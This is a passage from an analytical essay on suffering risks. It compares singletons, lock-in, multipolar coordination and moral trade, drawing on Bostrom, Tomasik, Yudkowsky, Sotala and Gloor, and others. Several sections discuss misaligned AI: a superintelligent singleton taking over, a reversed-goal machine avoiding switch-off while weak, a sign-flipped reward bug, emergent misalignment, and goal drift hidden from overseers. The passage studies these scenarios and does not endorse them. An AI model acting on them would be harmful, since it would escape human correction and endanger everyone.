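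The 54% figure depends heavily on the 15 possible errors being independent. If no two could occur together, as with punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently, the chance of at least one error would rise to 75%. If we were making either all of them or none, it would be only 5%. Williams thinks a full list would have far more than 15 items, some of them much likelier than 5%, and would include errors that hardly anyone has considered. For instance, each human head might contain a second, subordinate mind that takes orders from the dominant half of the brain, in which case America would have 300 million slaves whom nobody has tried to help.

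Many of the possible moral errors have little to do with suffering, however. More than 800,000 American couples divorce each year, which Williams says could be a catastrophe if keeping promises matters as much as not harming people. But a singleton would not create an s-risk by being permanently wrong about divorce. The errors that could create one are mostly about whose interests matter morally. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year, and if killing a pig were even a hundredth as bad as killing a person, this would be as bad as killing a million people.

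The same caution applies to *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). MacAskill expects a civilisation that survives this century to achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future. Such a civilisation could fall short because people never created the best things they could have, and its future might contain no suffering.

Williams also assumes that there are objective moral facts, but the argument about s-risks does not require them. Whether a digital mind suffers is a question of fact, and someone who sees morality as a matter of preference can still strongly prefer that it not suffer. As MacAskill points out, someone who rejects moral facts can still worry that the future will conflict with the values they would hold after careful reflection.

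### Suffering subroutines

A superintelligence might divide its work among vast numbers of subordinate programs. Sotala and Gloor call these programs suffering subroutines if they can suffer. Their designer need not want them to suffer, only to find that something like pain is an efficient way to guide their behaviour. Sotala and Gloor describe three ways in which this could happen:

- The AI's makers tell it to care only about humans, or about minds that resemble human ones closely enough.
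- They try to give it human values and fail, so that it puts no weight on suffering.
- They give it a goal such as classical utilitarianism, which counts suffering as bad but may count delay as worse.

In the third case, an AI with good intentions could still cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Suppose the AI could either build settlement robots now that would suffer, or spend a year designing robots that wouldn't. Waiting a year would mean the loss of about 3 × 10^21 potential lives, so an AI that took the estimate literally might accept an enormous amount of suffering to avoid the delay. Some classical utilitarians might agree with that choice, but it would still increase expected suffering.

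Suffering could also occur inside simulations. An AI might simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, study their psychology and then delete them. To estimate its chances of meeting other civilisations, it might also replay the evolution of life on Earth, with all its hungry and injured animals.

The number of programs that would suffer by accident depends on what suffering requires. An indifferent builder would create a great many if very simple algorithms can suffer, but might create few if suffering requires a specific kind of self-model. Nobody knows which is true, so a singleton could make the mistake of creating such programs through ignorance as easily as through bad values.

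Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligent singleton would have less reason than humans to care about others. Humans evolved empathy in circumstances where others could return a kindness or avenge an injury. A singleton depends on nobody's goodwill, so it gains nothing by being considerate. It might still care about others for their own sake if its makers had given it that concern, but it would have no incentive to develop it later.

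This point favours a multipolar world less than it might seem to. Rival powers have reason to consider one another's interests, but a subroutine that can suffer, like a hen, has no bargaining power. It benefits from rivalry only if some power already cares about it and can persuade or pay the others to treat it better.

An AI that learned its values from people could also learn their moral errors. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might give women "improper" dreams, and they thought preventing those dreams mattered more than preventing the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to past values might make similar trade-offs on a far larger scale.

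### How lock-in could work

Human societies have usually had time to recover from their mistakes, because no generation could bind all the later ones, though some have tried. In 1861 the United States Congress, hoping to avert civil war, passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented any later amendment on the subject. Too few states ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed the amendment, since they might have turned out to be wrong about slavery.

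A singleton with advanced AI might succeed where Congress failed. According to *What is lock-in?*, the physicist Jess Riedel considers values locked in if an artificial general intelligence (AGI) forms a singleton and its values do not change over time. Assadi defines AGI as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or more effectively than people. Assadi's account of how an AGI could keep values stable draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman.

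The process would begin with a durable record of the founders' values. Writing already carries values across centuries, but books burn or decay, and they never capture everything their authors meant. AGI systems could hold a much more detailed record, protect the computers that stored it, and repair damage by comparing copies. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, and the system restores whatever the majority of copies agree on. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 checks with three copies, and about once in two billion with eleven.

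This is the best-supported step, since engineers already use error correction, but the arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. The step also covers only the preservation of the record. Someone would still have to decide whether an instruction to respect every person applies to emulated minds, and that interpretation can change even if the wording is perfectly preserved.

Values also change because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AGI need not age, and it could copy itself like other software. Assadi suggests that human rulers might achieve something similar if medicine could extend life indefinitely. Reform in the Soviet Union and China came after Stalin and Mao died, so such long lives might remove one of the main ways bad rule has ended. But they would not guarantee fixed opinions, because people also change their minds while alive.

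If an AGI's goals drifted, its operators could restore an earlier copy, but only if they noticed the drift and still wanted to reverse it. Assadi observes elsewhere that the workings of future AI systems may be about as hard to inspect as human brains, which would make drift difficult to detect. Restoration would also undo improvements. For example, an AGI founded to serve humans might come to believe, on good evidence, that its own subroutines were in pain, and begin to protect them. Overseers loyal to the founders could see this as a fault and replace the AGI with a copy that didn't care.

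By definition, a singleton would also have no rivals to conquer it or force it to adapt, but it is uncertain whether anyone could sustain one indefinitely. Assadi notes that a world government could last a million years and still rule for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life. However, a million years might be more than enough time for astronomical suffering to occur.

Assadi says that a civilisation run by AGIs might be able to stop its values from changing if the AGIs' goals stay the same, but does not claim that anyone knows how to build AGIs with stable goals. Complete success may not be necessary, however, since religions and political constitutions have preserved some of their founders' decisions for centuries using only books and institutions.

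### How several powers might correct an error

According to Williams, a society that wants to correct a moral catastrophe has to recognise what it is doing wrong and then be able to stop.

Recognizing a moral error usually requires several people to combine what they know. A philosopher may work out that it is wrong to kill self-aware beings, a scientist may discover that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer may design a net that spares them. The dolphins keep dying until somebody puts this knowledge together and convinces the fishermen or the legislators who regulate them. Stopping the error requires a flexible society with money to spare. If Americans decided to give up meat, about half a million meat-processing workers would need new jobs, and farmers would have to plant different crops.

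Williams writes about how one society should reform itself and doesn't discuss whether the world should have one government or many. But value pluralism, in which groups with different values each keep some real power, might help with both tasks. Dissenters who control territory or wealth can keep developing a view that the majority finds absurd. They can also put it into practice, which lets everyone else see whether it is as ruinous as its opponents predicted. If it works, others can copy it at less risk.

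A simple model shows how much this might matter. Suppose a society that ignores digital minds has a 5% chance in each century of recognising its mistake. A single world society would take twenty centuries on average. Among ten societies that thought independently, the first would recognise the mistake in about two and a half centuries on average. If its example persuaded the rest within another five, the mistake would be gone everywhere within about seven and a half centuries on average, instead of twenty.

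Almost all of that benefit comes from reform spreading. If the first society's example had no influence, each of the others would still take twenty centuries on average to reform, and expected suffering would be the same as with one society. The independence assumption is also generous. None of today's nearly 200 countries has abolished animal farming. Bad practices can also spread by example, especially profitable ones, and a society that gives up a profitable cruelty may lose ground to those that keep it.

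A singleton could let its provinces experiment, as Bostrom suggests, but dissenters would keep their resources only as long as the central authority allowed it. An authority sure of its own values might see no reason to support experiments based on values it considered wrong.

### Division can also preserve errors

Most lock-in mechanisms don't need a singleton. Any power with AGI could store its values, copy its officials and restore earlier versions of them. It would lack only safety from rivals, which a strong defensive advantage could provide. Assadi gives the example of the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on remote islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from good land on the major continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the Andamans, so the islanders could keep their way of life. Similar barriers could protect a society that mistreated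 digital minds. The barriers might eventually become absolute, since the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years, after which no reform could spread between them.

In a divided world without such barriers, competition can force people to adopt practices they would not have chosen. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen farming if humanity could have decided together. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. People who preferred the old life had to move, die or take up farming. Division gave them no lasting protection and made the change almost impossible to reverse. Assadi suggests that if technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that are most competitive at that point could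 remain dominant indefinitely.

So pluralism corrects errors best under fairly special conditions. The powers must be secure enough to try reforms that put them at a competitive disadvantage, and open and connected enough to learn from one another's successes.

### Locking in protection

The methods that would make a moral error permanent could also preserve a moral protection. A singleton founded by people who cared about digital minds could forbid anyone to make them suffer, and enforce the ban even when its later subjects cared less. Moral progress isn't guaranteed to continue, so stopping change might prevent a decline.

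Suppose that without lock-in, opinion would swing back and forth and leave digital minds unprotected 40% of the time, while a singleton founded today would have a 70% chance of leaving them unprotected permanently. If unprotected minds suffer equally in both worlds, expected suffering is higher under the singleton, in the ratio of 70 to 40. But over a long enough future, the world without lock-in would almost certainly have at least one period of astronomical suffering, while the singleton would have a 30% chance of avoiding it altogether. If people waited to found the singleton until its chance of leaving digital minds unprotected had fallen to 30%, it would have both lower expected suffering than the world without lock-in and a better chance of avoiding astronomical suffering altogether.

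A ban could also contain an error. Sotala and Gloor cite a US National Research Council committee, which concluded that at least all vertebrates should count as capable of feeling pain. A permanent law that protected only vertebrates would have seemed generous for most of history, but it would leave out every digital mind.

Williams's criticism of Prohibition suggests a better design. The Eighteenth Amendment banned alcohol in the Constitution, although Congress could have asked only for the power to regulate it by ordinary law. Later legislators knew far more about how the ban had worked but needed another amendment to end it. By the same reasoning, a singleton could make the duty to prevent severe suffering permanent but leave open the question of which beings can suffer. Its officials might still answer that question badly, but their successors could correct them.

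### The long reflection

A singleton might also put off its irreversible decisions. Some philosophers propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself reasonably safe and then think carefully about its values before settling its long-term future. MacAskill treats this as one possible form of what he calls viatopia, a society that can guide itself toward a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. Such a society would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, allow for many moral views, keep many possible futures open and make major decisions thoughtfully. He thinks that people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake.

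A singleton would be well placed to reflect on moral questions before settling space, because it would have no rivals who could settle it first. In a multipolar world, each power might agree that reflection was wise and still send out settlers before its rivals could.

Suffering would continue during a long period of moral reflection. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. At that rate, people would kill 68 trillion animals during a thousand years of reflection. That would be terrible, but the number is tiny compared with the 10^25 minds that a single star might support, so avoiding a permanent error could justify a long delay. The case for delay would be weaker if people were already running digital minds on an astronomical scale, because those minds might suffer throughout it.

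Reflection might also end in the wrong answer. Assadi gives three reasons why moral views might converge, but presents them only as possibilities. Many disagreements may be about facts that better research could settle, there may be objective moral truths to discover, or people with different values may reach similar conclusions after reflection. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely that future people will home in on the narrow range of very good futures. But avoiding astronomical suffering only requires people to agree to rule out the worst futures, which seems easier, provided they recognise all the victims.

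The hardest problem may be ending the period of reflection on fair terms. MacAskill's proposals for keeping options open include explicitly temporary commitments. Williams similarly recommends sunset clauses, under which a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it. In an ordinary state, a court or an opposition party can insist that a law has expired. A singleton's rulers could announce that the reflection was complete and that they had been right, and no outside power could make them reopen it. MacAskill doesn't say that viatopia requires a singleton, and he lists reducing the risk that a few people gain too much power as a promising way to improve the long-term future.

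## The view that the kind of singleton decides

Leaders of a world dictatorship who declared their own moral reflection complete might rule permanently, but voters in a world republic could replace such leaders at the next election. Several other arguments about singletons also hold only for some kinds, so the category may be too broad for a single answer. Bostrom thinks all singletons share only the ability to solve global coordination problems. A singleton could use that ability to protect digital minds or to exploit them more efficiently.

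### The varieties

Bostrom describes six main kinds of singleton. A world republic and a world dictatorship are governments in the ordinary sense. A superintelligent machine would be a singleton if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. A dominant "transcending upload", a person whose mind runs on a computer and has become superintelligent through enhancement, would also be a singleton.

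The other two kinds of singleton need no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same basic values, and together they count as a single agency. In the other, a moral code is self-enforcing because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose a follower gains 1 unit from each dealing with another follower, but loses 0.4 units in every dealing by keeping to the code. Once more than 40% of people follow the code, everyone else does better by joining. Bostrom adds that people must be able to monitor compliance, and that a code too vague to coordinate a whole society would not amount to a singleton.

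A seventh kind of singleton, the minimal enforcer, prevents a short list of harms and otherwise leaves people alone. It is based on Bostrom's suggestion that a machine could stay in the background and uphold a few conditions.

The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments so far, and nobody has measured them. "Good" means strong protection against the danger in that column, and "poor" means little or none. In the last column, the ratings are for the ability to correct moral errors.

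| Kind | Competitive pressure | Conflict and threats | Deliberate cruelty | Indifference | Correcting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World republic | Fair: it can regulate copying, but industries will lobby against this | Good: courts and police replace wars | Fair: voters can remove a cruel leader but may want harsh punishments | Fair: reformers can campaign, but the victims may have no vote | Good: elections and open debate allow reversals |
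| World dictatorship | Fair: the ruler can stop it but may want the output | Fair: foreign wars end, but the ruler can threaten anyone | Poor: nobody can stop a sadistic ruler | Poor: the ruler can ignore reformers | Poor: critics are in danger, and reform may have to wait for the ruler's death |
| Superintelligent machine | Good: nobody can outcompete it | Good: nobody on its territory could hope to defeat it | Fair: it has no evolved sadism but could learn cruelty from people | Poor: it has no empathy unless its makers supply it | Poor: it may preserve its goals indefinitely |
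| Dominant uploaded person | Fair: the ruler's own copies might compete | Fair: those copies might also quarrel | Poor: human vengefulness gains enormous power | Fair: human empathy may survive enhancement | Poor: the ruler need never die |
| Shared values | Good: people with the same goals have little reason to compete | Good: they also have little to fight over | Fair: the shared values might still endorse cruel punishments | Fair: everyone protects the victims, or nobody does | Poor: no dissenters remain |
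| Self-enforcing moral code | Fair: followers can favour those who hold back | Fair: followers can punish attackers, but a large group might break away | Fair: followers can shun cruel people if they find out | Poor: it gives people no reason to help those who cannot return favours | Poor: proposing a change may cost someone their standing |
| Minimal enforcer | Poor: ordinary economic pressure continues | Good: it bans war and extortion | Good: it bans torture everywhere, if the list covers the victims | Poor: lawful industries can still cause suffering | Fair: people can reform everything except the list |

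No kind of singleton rates poorly on conflict, so the argument that a singleton would reduce war applies fairly well to all of them. None rates well on indifference, because the victims depend on somebody happening to care about them. The kind of singleton matters more in the other three columns.

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, since one danger might cause thousands of times as much suffering as another. If most future suffering were a by-product of industry, a minimal enforcer would do little good despite its two high ratings.

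### The minimal enforcer

A minimal enforcer may appeal to people who fear both cruelty and powerful rulers. Bostrom argues that a machine could fill this role without the usual faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity or a tendency to expand their own powers. He claims only that some possible singletons would lack these faults.

An enforcer with badly chosen rules could be worse than no enforcer. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty. If eight billion people each received a planet, and one in a million used it to torture digital minds, there would be 8,000 such planets. An enforcer that guarded the borders would also stop neighbours from intervening.

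The list therefore has to cover what people do on their own territory, and the people who write it may disagree about what counts as cruelty. Those who want criminals to suffer might exempt punishment, and future technology might keep prisoners alive indefinitely to endure it. Others might exempt entertainment. Players of computer games routinely kill thousands of simulated opponents, and Sotala and Gloor worry that characters in future games could suffer.

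The result would also depend on the voting rule. Suppose ten factions write the list, and each independently objects to one proposed ban in five. If every faction has a veto, about 11% of the proposals pass. If six votes are enough, about 97% pass, but factions that expect to lose important votes then have a reason to oppose creating the enforcer.

Digital minds make the list even harder to write. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that some digital minds might have moral or political claims, but that current human norms should not always be applied to them unchanged. For example, it is unclear whether a ban on killing would cover deleting one of a thousand identical copies of a mind.

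Leaving digital minds off the list would exclude most of the potential victims of astronomical suffering. But protecting them means inspecting private computers, so the enforcer, though minimal in its aims, would have surveillance powers that any dictator would want.

Whoever ran the enforcer could use its powers for other purposes. A machine with fixed goals might not do this, but it could still expand its role if its makers worded the goals badly. Suppose the chance that someone is secretly running a torture program is 1% with yearly inspections, 0.1% with constant monitoring, and 0.01% with a ban on private computers. A machine told to minimize the chance would ban private computers, while one told to keep it below 0.5% could stop at monitoring.

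A permanent list would make any omission permanent, but if people could amend it freely, they could turn the enforcer into an ordinary world government one rule at a time. The compromise Prohibition suggested, a fixed duty with an open list of victims, might work here too if adding new kinds of crime were also very hard.

### Three superintelligent machines

A superintelligent machine could be the best or the worst kind of singleton, depending on its goals. One with humane values would try to avoid causing astronomical suffering and to stop others from causing it. But *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) warns that a machine aligned with society's current values could lock in society's moral blind spots, and might run factory farms forever.

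An indifferent machine would pursue a goal unrelated to anyone's welfare, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It might kill everyone to use their resources. That would leave no humans to suffer, though most people would consider human extinction the worst possible outcome. The machine could still create subroutines that suffer, or simulate animals in pain, if doing so helped it make paperclips.

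People who control a machine may want to fill the universe with living beings, some of whom will suffer. It is therefore unclear whether an indifferent machine would cause more suffering than one under human control, and *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2014) leaves the question open.

The third machine has goals that are almost humane but contain a mistake. Sotala and Gloor think a small change to goals that would produce a utopia could cause much more suffering than completely alien goals would.

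### The near-miss argument

On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik calls this kind of mistake a "near miss". A machine built to make paperclips has no particular reason to create minds, but one that narrowly misses human values may create vast numbers of them. In his milder example, people ask a machine to create as many happy creatures as possible. The machine gets happiness slightly wrong, and the creatures develop depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

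In his extreme example, the machine has a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign of its goal, so it tries to make the universe as bad as possible by human standards. The result gets worse the more accurately its makers described what they cared about. For example, if they had come to care about insects, the machine would torment insects too.

Tomasik also gives an example of an almost correct message doing more harm than a meaningless one. In 2016, hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A campaign aide meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into Podesta's account. Tomasik says things would have been fine if the aide had replied with gibberish.

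A reversed goal is especially worrying for people who want to reduce suffering, because suffering could increase far more than it could fall. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A machine with the goal of reducing suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while a machine with the reversed goal would cause the full amount. If the chance of a reversal were above one in a million, giving the machine this goal would increase expected suffering. At one in 100,000, the expected harm would be about ten times the largest possible benefit. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no firm view on whether its conclusion is right.

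He thinks the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people put more work into aligning AI with human values. The machine's goals would be nowhere near human ones if no one did this work, and there would be no miss if it succeeded completely. More research could therefore increase or reduce the risk, depending on how far researchers have already come.

Tomasik also doubts that near misses are the worst outcomes overall. A machine that misunderstands happiness may still avoid torture, while a paperclip maker's goal would not rule out simulating people in agony. A near-miss machine might also misunderstand what makes a mind conscious, and so create fewer minds that can suffer than a fully aligned one would.

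### Keeping away from the worst designs

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that designers should keep a powerful AI's design far from any that could produce a fate worse than death. If V stands for everything humans value, a single sign error could turn a machine that maximises V into one that maximises −V. Even without such an error, an extortionist could threaten the machine with the outcome that V ranks lowest.

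One possible fix resembles a surrogate goal. The designers give the machine a stronger aversion to one harmless thing than to anything else, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code on it. If an error reversed its goal, the machine would fill the universe with that paper. Extortionists would threaten to print the code. But Yudkowsky expects the machine to infer that anyone who printed the code would do so only because of its aversion, and to leave the aversion out of any successor it builds. The designers could instead choose something harmless that would occasionally happen anyway, which would give the machine a reason to keep the aversion.

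Yudkowsky prefers not to give early machines a full description of human values. These machines would instead do limited tasks and avoid any effect on the world that their operators had not approved. People labelling their training examples could give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad", which would make an error less likely to steer a machine toward the latter.

This advice suits a machine with limited tasks better than a permanent ruler. A singleton can hardly prevent astronomical suffering everywhere if it doesn't know what suffering is. Even a minimal enforcer would need a list of the worst things people can do, and if its goal were reversed, it would try to do everything on that list.

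### How likely is a near miss?

Yudkowsky thinks a machine is unlikely to cause an outcome worse than extinction, because most simple goals would lead it only to kill people. But a programming mistake has already reversed an AI's goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a language model that learned from human ratings until a bug reversed the sign of its reward. That would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed a penalty that kept the model's writing close to natural language, and the model produced fluent text that was as bad as possible by the raters' standards.

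Participants in an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, disagreed about what this implies for more powerful systems. Sceptics argued that for such a catastrophe to happen, almost everything else about the machine would have to work perfectly. A reversed machine with a poor description of human values would use people as fuel or building material. A machine that learned from scratch with a reversed goal would also behave badly while it was still too weak to stop anyone from switching it off. One sceptic estimated a chance of less than one in a million that such a machine would kill everyone before anyone noticed.

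Others replied that an AI might learn faster than expected, that its makers might be negligent or in a race, and that the error might occur after training. One worried participant lowered an estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000, which is still more than 30 times Tomasik's threshold. The sceptic's figure is below the threshold. All these numbers, including the threshold, are guesses, so they cannot settle whether giving a machine concern for suffering is too dangerous.

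The sceptics' point about early detection is convincing for a reversed goal, which would be hard to overlook, but much weaker for Tomasik's milder example. A machine with a slightly wrong concept of happiness might pass every test its makers thought of, especially if they shared the mistake. A future under this machine would contain much less suffering per mind than one under a machine with a reversed goal, but it seems considerably more likely.

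Recent experiments suggest that a narrow flaw in training can have broad effects, though not reliably. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then behaved badly in unrelated situations. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result but concluded from tests of 12 other models that the effect is far from universal. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, discussed whether good behaviour might spread in the same way. These experiments are only indirect evidence about a singleton with almost humane goals.

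### If nobody can choose the kind

Knowing which kind of singleton would be best helps little if nobody can choose which one forms. If superintelligence is by far the most likely route to one, as Sotala and Gloor believe, the merits of a world republic hardly affect whether a singleton would raise or lower the risk.

The computer scientist Mark Miller is wary of superintelligent singletons in general. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's description of his debate with Yudkowsky, Miller sees such a singleton as the greatest danger, and opposes a treaty banning superintelligence because he thinks a pause would make a singleton more likely.

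A singleton may also change from one kind into another. If a world republic had a 1% chance per century of becoming a permanent dictatorship, the chance of this happening within 10,000 years would be 63%. A machine with stable goals might change less, but that would be reassuring only if its goals were good.

If people can't choose which kind of singleton forms, the comparison depends on expected suffering across all the kinds that might form. Suppose a singleton has a 60% chance of being humane, with 1 unit of suffering, a 39% chance of being indifferent, with 50 units, and a 1% chance of being a disastrous near miss, with 10,000. Expected suffering is then about 120 units, of which the near miss accounts for 100. If a lasting multipolar world would contain 40 units, the singleton is worse on average, even though it has a 60% chance of turning out better.

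But the kind of singleton still matters, because people may be able to influence which kind emerges. If designers cut the chance of a near miss to 0.1%, and the machines that would have been near misses were indifferent instead, the singleton's average would fall to about 31 units, less than in the multipolar world.

Attempts to improve the odds could also backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) warns that many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences and some might make s-risks worse. In the original example, a project that halved the chance of an indifferent machine but doubled the chance of a near miss would make a humane singleton more likely but raise expected suffering from about 120 units to about 211.

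## The view that rival powers can coordinate without a ruler

If an attempt to build a humane singleton could produce a disastrous one, it might be safer to seek the same benefits without a singleton. Some writers think independent powers could get most of these benefits by agreement. They could restrain competition by treaty, bargain instead of fighting, and pay one another to give up cruel practices. If one turned bad, the others would remain.

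### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied doesn't count, because the parties chose it. Three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that people don't want.
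- Strong coordination among many powers could achieve the same ban by agreement.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each power ignore its competitors, since falling behind would no longer put it in danger.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future if none of these conditions held. On that assumption, the chance of an unchosen future is at least the chance that all three fail:

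P(unchosen future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

As an illustration, if a world government has a 50% chance of forming, strong coordination has a 40% chance without one, and a strong defensive advantage has a 30% chance if both fail, the bound is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%. The real figure could be higher, because a world government might form and still fail to control competition. Assadi would also adjust the result for the chance that humanity dies out first. A 20% chance of extinction would lower the bound to about 17%.

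If a world government has no chance of forming and the other numbers stay the same, the formula's bound doubles from 21% to 42%. The chance of strong coordination would have to rise from 40% to 70% to bring the bound back to 21%. Assadi nevertheless suggests that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government, which could become a global tyranny.

These percentages don't measure the chance of astronomical suffering. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an unchosen future would be, and people could also choose a cruel one. A strong defensive advantage would be an unreliable way to prevent suffering, because it would protect cruel rulers along with everyone else. So the view that the world can do without a singleton depends mainly on whether rival powers can coordinate.

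### Agreements without an enforcer

In a 1968 essay, Garrett Hardin assumed that only the state could stop people from ruining resources they share. Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that managed without it. Assadi describes one of them, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who agreed in the 1970s to limit the number of fishing licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting places, moved one spot along each day, and monitored one another without an outside authority. Governments have sometimes done something similar, as when they agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

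These examples show that people can coordinate without a ruler, but preventing suffering is harder. Overfishing hurts the fishers themselves, and damage to the ozone layer threatens every country. Powers that profited from the labor of suffering digital workers would have to give up some of that profit for the sake of others.

Technology might make agreements easier to keep. Cryptography could one day let a state prove how strong it is without revealing secrets an enemy could use. Treaties could also require deposits that cheaters would forfeit if caught. If a power would gain 10 by cheating, and inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, any deposit above 20 would make cheating unprofitable. Rivals might even jointly build robots, called "treaty bots", that would enforce an agreement against either side.

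A deposit would not deter a power that expected cheating to bring it permanent supremacy, because the winner could take the deposit back. Jointly built machines could contain hidden sabotage. Assadi mentions a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead.

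### What rivals gain by compromising

Rivals will try to solve these problems only if they expect to gain from a deal. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, and animal welfarists, who want to end most of that suffering even if it means eliminating habitats. Each movement has a 50% chance of taking control of the future. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 50 on average.

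They could instead agree to eliminate 60% of the wild animals that suffer, keeping some of every species and starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If each side considers this result 60% as good as total victory, both do better than by fighting. Both gain because they care most about different things, and the gain would vanish if their values were exact opposites.

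Compromise still favours the stronger side. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, they would refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them. Tomasik applies a standard solution from bargaining theory, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get by fighting. For the range of possible deals in his example, this solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. That is better for the welfarists than the 20 they could expect from a fight, but it leaves many animals suffering.

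The same reasoning leads Tomasik to advise against trying to stop space settlement, although he expects it to increase suffering. He thinks opponents are very unlikely to stop it, and would be more likely to get at least part of what they want by accepting settlement in return for stronger safeguards.

Some agents would rather gamble on controlling everything than compromise. If an agent values resources in proportion to the square of their amount, a 50% chance of controlling everything is worth twice as much to it as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. But people also pass up deals that seem to benefit both sides. Toby Ord suggested in 2008 that campaigners for and against gun control could cut their spending by the same amount and give the money to a charity they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranged this. He suggests that each side may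 overrate its own effectiveness, or that donors may care more about showing which side they are on.

### Paying to prevent suffering

In *moral trade*, at least one side makes a deal because it wants a better world, as when someone buys a caged bird to set it free. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that such trade could protect digital minds even if most people cared little about them. A minority that cared could pay the rest to treat these minds better, provided that doing so was cheap.

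Suppose digital workers who don't suffer are slightly slower, so that switching to them would cost the majority 0.1% of all resources. A minority holding 1% of all resources would pay as much as half its share, or 0.5% of the total, for the switch. Any payment between 0.1% and 0.5% benefits both sides. At 0.3%, the majority gains 0.2% after covering its costs, and the minority pays 0.2% less than it was willing to.

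The deal depends on what the minority owns. The table assumes that it would always pay up to half its share.

| Minority's share of all resources | Most it would pay | Does a deal exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Yes |
| 0.3% | 0.15% | Yes, but only just |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | No |
| 0% | 0% | No |

The suffering is equally bad in every row, and the minority cares about it equally. But if the minority has no power, it has nothing to offer and the suffering continues. Forethought similarly lists concentrated power as an obstacle to moral trade, because when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the right moral views. Dividing the world among several powers doesn't guarantee a deal, since the people who care might be poor everywhere. A singleton that reliably protected the minority's property would allow the same trade.

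Trade is also harder when the minority consists of many people. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is about things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Everyone who wants such a thing gets it whether or not they pay, so each would prefer the others to pay.

If a million people shared the minority's 1%, they might sign a contract that took effect only if everyone joined, but any one person could block it by refusing. If the contract required only 90% of them to join, each person could hope that the others would reach the threshold without them. People who could edit their own minds might even stop caring about the victims before anyone asked them to contribute.

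Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can fully solve this problem and currently favours taxation. It recommends spreading power widely but keeping one government, or a fairly small number, that can make people contribute. It warns against having millions of independent states with no way to compel contributions. This counts against doing without a ruler, though less so if a few large states could tax their own citizens and then bargain with one another.

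### Threats and cruel preferences

Caring about victims also makes people easier to extort, and Forethought's 2025 essay warns that threats could undo much of the benefit of moral trade. If rivals used even a small share of their resources to carry out threats, the harm could outweigh much good. Even if nobody carried out a threat, compassionate people could still lose most of what they owned to extortion. The essay says it isn't obvious that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

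Trade gives more influence to whoever cares most and can pay, and some of these people may want the suffering for its own sake. Imagine a second minority that believes certain digital minds deserve punishment and would pay 0.6% of all resources to keep them in pain. If the majority freed these minds, it would lose that payment and the 0.1% in output, a total of 0.7%. The compassionate minority can offer only 0.5%, so the minds go on suffering.

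Forethought's 2026 paper acknowledges that people might coordinate on bad goals such as excessive punishment, but argues that the benefits of coordination would probably outweigh this harm because most people's values aren't directly opposed. Coordination may make the future better overall, but a small group of sadists could still cause astronomical suffering.

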